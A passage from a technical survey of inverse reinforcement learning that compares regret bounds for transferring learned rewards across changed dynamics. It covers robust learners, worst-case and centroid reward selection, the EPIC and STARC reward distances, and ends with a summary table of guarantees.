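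In the paper's version, the learner has ε = 0 and the expert has ε > 0. For ε = 0.05, the expert lands in the bad state 5% of the time by chance, and the learner reproduces this by choosing the bad action 5% of the time. At γ = 0.9, the learner loses 0.9 in discounted reward, while the bound is 9. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight. The example confirms that the loss can grow linearly with the mismatch, but the loss is smaller than the bound by a factor of H_γ.

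The robust algorithm corrects this behavior by training the learner with an opponent that takes over its action with probability 1 − α and chooses the worst one. With 1 − α = 0.05 in the example, the opponent accounts for the expert's bad luck, so the learner always chooses the good action and loses nothing. Its general bound is worse than the original because it adds the term 2H_γ²R(1 − α). In gridworlds, the robust learner kept most of its performance as the mismatch grew, but it sometimes did slightly worse than the standard method when the expert's environment had little noise.

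The bound of Viano and colleagues can be much smaller than the one based on principal angles. One example is a problem with 36 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, where one percentage point of probability moves within one row of the transition matrix. In normalized units, their bound is 0.18. If we bound the angle by the change in the dynamics, the single-expert bound without curvature is 9.2, which is too large to be useful. Much of the difference comes from the reward ambiguity. Their learner matches outcomes in the target directly, so it does not matter which feasible reward it finds.

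Transferring a reward can also work better than the approach of Viano and colleagues. In the earlier example, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 in the source and 0.25 in the target, regardless of the agent's action. Every reward that fits the expert therefore transfers perfectly. The bound of Viano and colleagues is 9 in normalized units, and their learner cannot match the expert at all because it has no influence over its state. For small changes in the dynamics, the quadratic single-expert bound with perfect data also shrinks faster than theirs, because it depends on the square of the angle, while theirs is linear in the transition distance.

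### Choosing one reward from the set

A learner that can neither collect better demonstrations nor justify a strong assumption must still pick a reward. Two papers suggest ways to do this without making the feasible set smaller. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2026) proposes planning for the worst reward in the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead uses the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of the set.

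The two criteria generally lead to different rewards. For a fixed target policy with occupancy measure μ, the regret under a reward r is

f*(r) − ⟨r, μ⟩ + h̄(μ).

The regret is convex in r, so over a bounded polytope of rewards it is largest at a corner. The average regret over a distribution of rewards depends on μ only through −⟨r̄, μ⟩ + h̄(μ), where r̄ is the average reward, so the optimal policy for r̄ has the lowest average regret. Both facts also hold without a regularizer.

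In the two-state example with entropy regularization at τ = 1, the source expert chooses uniformly, so we can infer only that the reward depends on the state. Suppose we also know that the reward is 0 in state 0 and between −1 and 1 in state 1. The table below, which is not from either paper, gives the normalized regret in the target for four planning rewards.

| Planning reward in state 1 | Chance of leaving state 0 | Regret if the true reward is 1 | Regret if the true reward is −1 |
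|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0 |
| −0.36 | 0.34 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 0 (centroid) | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.12 |

If the two extremes are equally likely, planning with the centroid gives the lowest average regret, 0.051, but planning with −0.36 gives the lowest worst-case regret. The agent can never return from state 1, so a robust agent avoids it more strongly.

These choices reduce the single-source bias but do not remove it. If the feasible set is symmetric about its centroid, an arbitrary feasible reward can be as far from the true one as the set is wide, while the centroid is at most half that distance away. Choosing the centroid therefore halves the linear bound on the bias and quarters the quadratic bound. Both criteria also require bounded rewards. Otherwise, the feasible set extends infinitely far in the shaping directions, so it has no centroid and the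 worst-case regret can be unbounded.

### Distances between rewards

When researchers test a reward-learning method, they often know the true reward and want to compare the learned reward with it directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) introduced a distance called EPIC for this purpose in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It applies to rewards R(s, a, s') that may depend on the next state. EPIC first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

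R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where S, S' and A are independent random states and actions from distributions chosen in advance. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R does not change the result. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two processed rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It lies between 0 and 1 and ignores the scale of the rewards.

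Gleave and colleagues prove that when a policy is optimized for one reward, its regret under another is at most a constant times the EPIC distance between the two rewards. Computing this distance doesn't require the transition law, so the bound can hold in any environment. The constant does depend on the environment, because the transitions sampled to compute the distance must cover those that the two rewards' optimal policies make there.

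*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) defines distances between rewards in a particular environment. It uses the environment's transition law to remove every reward change that preserves the ordering of policies, except changes of scale. It then normalizes the rewards and measures how far apart they are. The resulting distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret in that environment.

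For rewards that depend only on (s, a), the linear bound on regret leads directly to an upper bound of this type. Let c(r) be the part of r that is perpendicular to U_P. Without a regularizer, we can rescale r so that c(r) is as long as c(r'), which gives

regret under r' ≤ 2‖c(r')‖ · ‖c(r)/‖c(r)‖ − c(r')/‖c(r')‖‖,

provided that neither c(r) nor c(r') is zero.

In the two-state example, the reward and its negation are both pure shaping under the source dynamics, so their STARC distance is zero. Under the target dynamics, the normalized rewards point in opposite directions, so the distance is as large as possible. A STARC distance computed in the source therefore guarantees nothing about the target. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 1, its maximum, in both environments.

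EPIC is therefore the safer check before a transfer, but source demonstrations may not be enough to make the EPIC distance small. If rewards depend only on (s, a) and the sample covers all transitions, the distance is zero only when the learner has recovered the reward up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. Demonstrations from one expert usually don't determine the reward that precisely.

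Ignoring scale also makes the EPIC and STARC distances unsuitable for regularized regret. For example, in a problem with one state, two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and τ = 1, a learner might recover twice the true reward. Both distances between the recovered and true rewards are then zero. But an agent trained on the recovered reward chooses the better action 88% of the time instead of 73%, and has a regularized regret of 0.067.

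### The guarantees side by side

In this table, the single-expert and two-expert regrets are in normalized units, and the other quantities are in the units used in the text. Sample sizes omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Work and setting | Main assumption | Error measure | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, one expert | Steep, strongly convex regularizer | Regularized regret under the true reward | (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ_R, D² sin² θ_max} |
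| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, two experts | Same, and θ₂ > 0 | Regularized regret under the true reward | ε̂/(ησ_R sin²(θ₂/2)) |
| Villin and colleagues, n rounds of m demonstrations in chosen environments | Entropy regularization, linear rewards, long enough warm-up | Worst regularized regret in the available environments | Order d⋆d_U/(nm) |
| Metelli and colleagues, no regularizer | Every source-feasible reward is feasible in the target | Difference in target action values between partner rewards | At most ε after γ²R²\|S\|\|A\|/((1 − γ')²(1 − γ)²ε²) samples |
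| Zhao and colleagues, no regularizer | Source data cover a good target policy up to a factor C | Loss under the exact reward with the same V and ζ | About ε after N⁴\|S\|²\|A\|C/ε² episodes |
| Viano and colleagues, state-only rewards | A target policy can match the expert's state shares | Plain reward compared with a learner without mismatch | γH_γ²R times the largest ℓ₁ change in a transition row |
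| EPIC, no regularizer | Sample covers the optimal policies' transitions | Plain regret between two known rewards | Constant times the distance, in any covered environment |
| STARC, no regularizer | Known dynamics | Worst-case plain regret between two known rewards | Upper and lower bounds proportional to the distance, in one environment |
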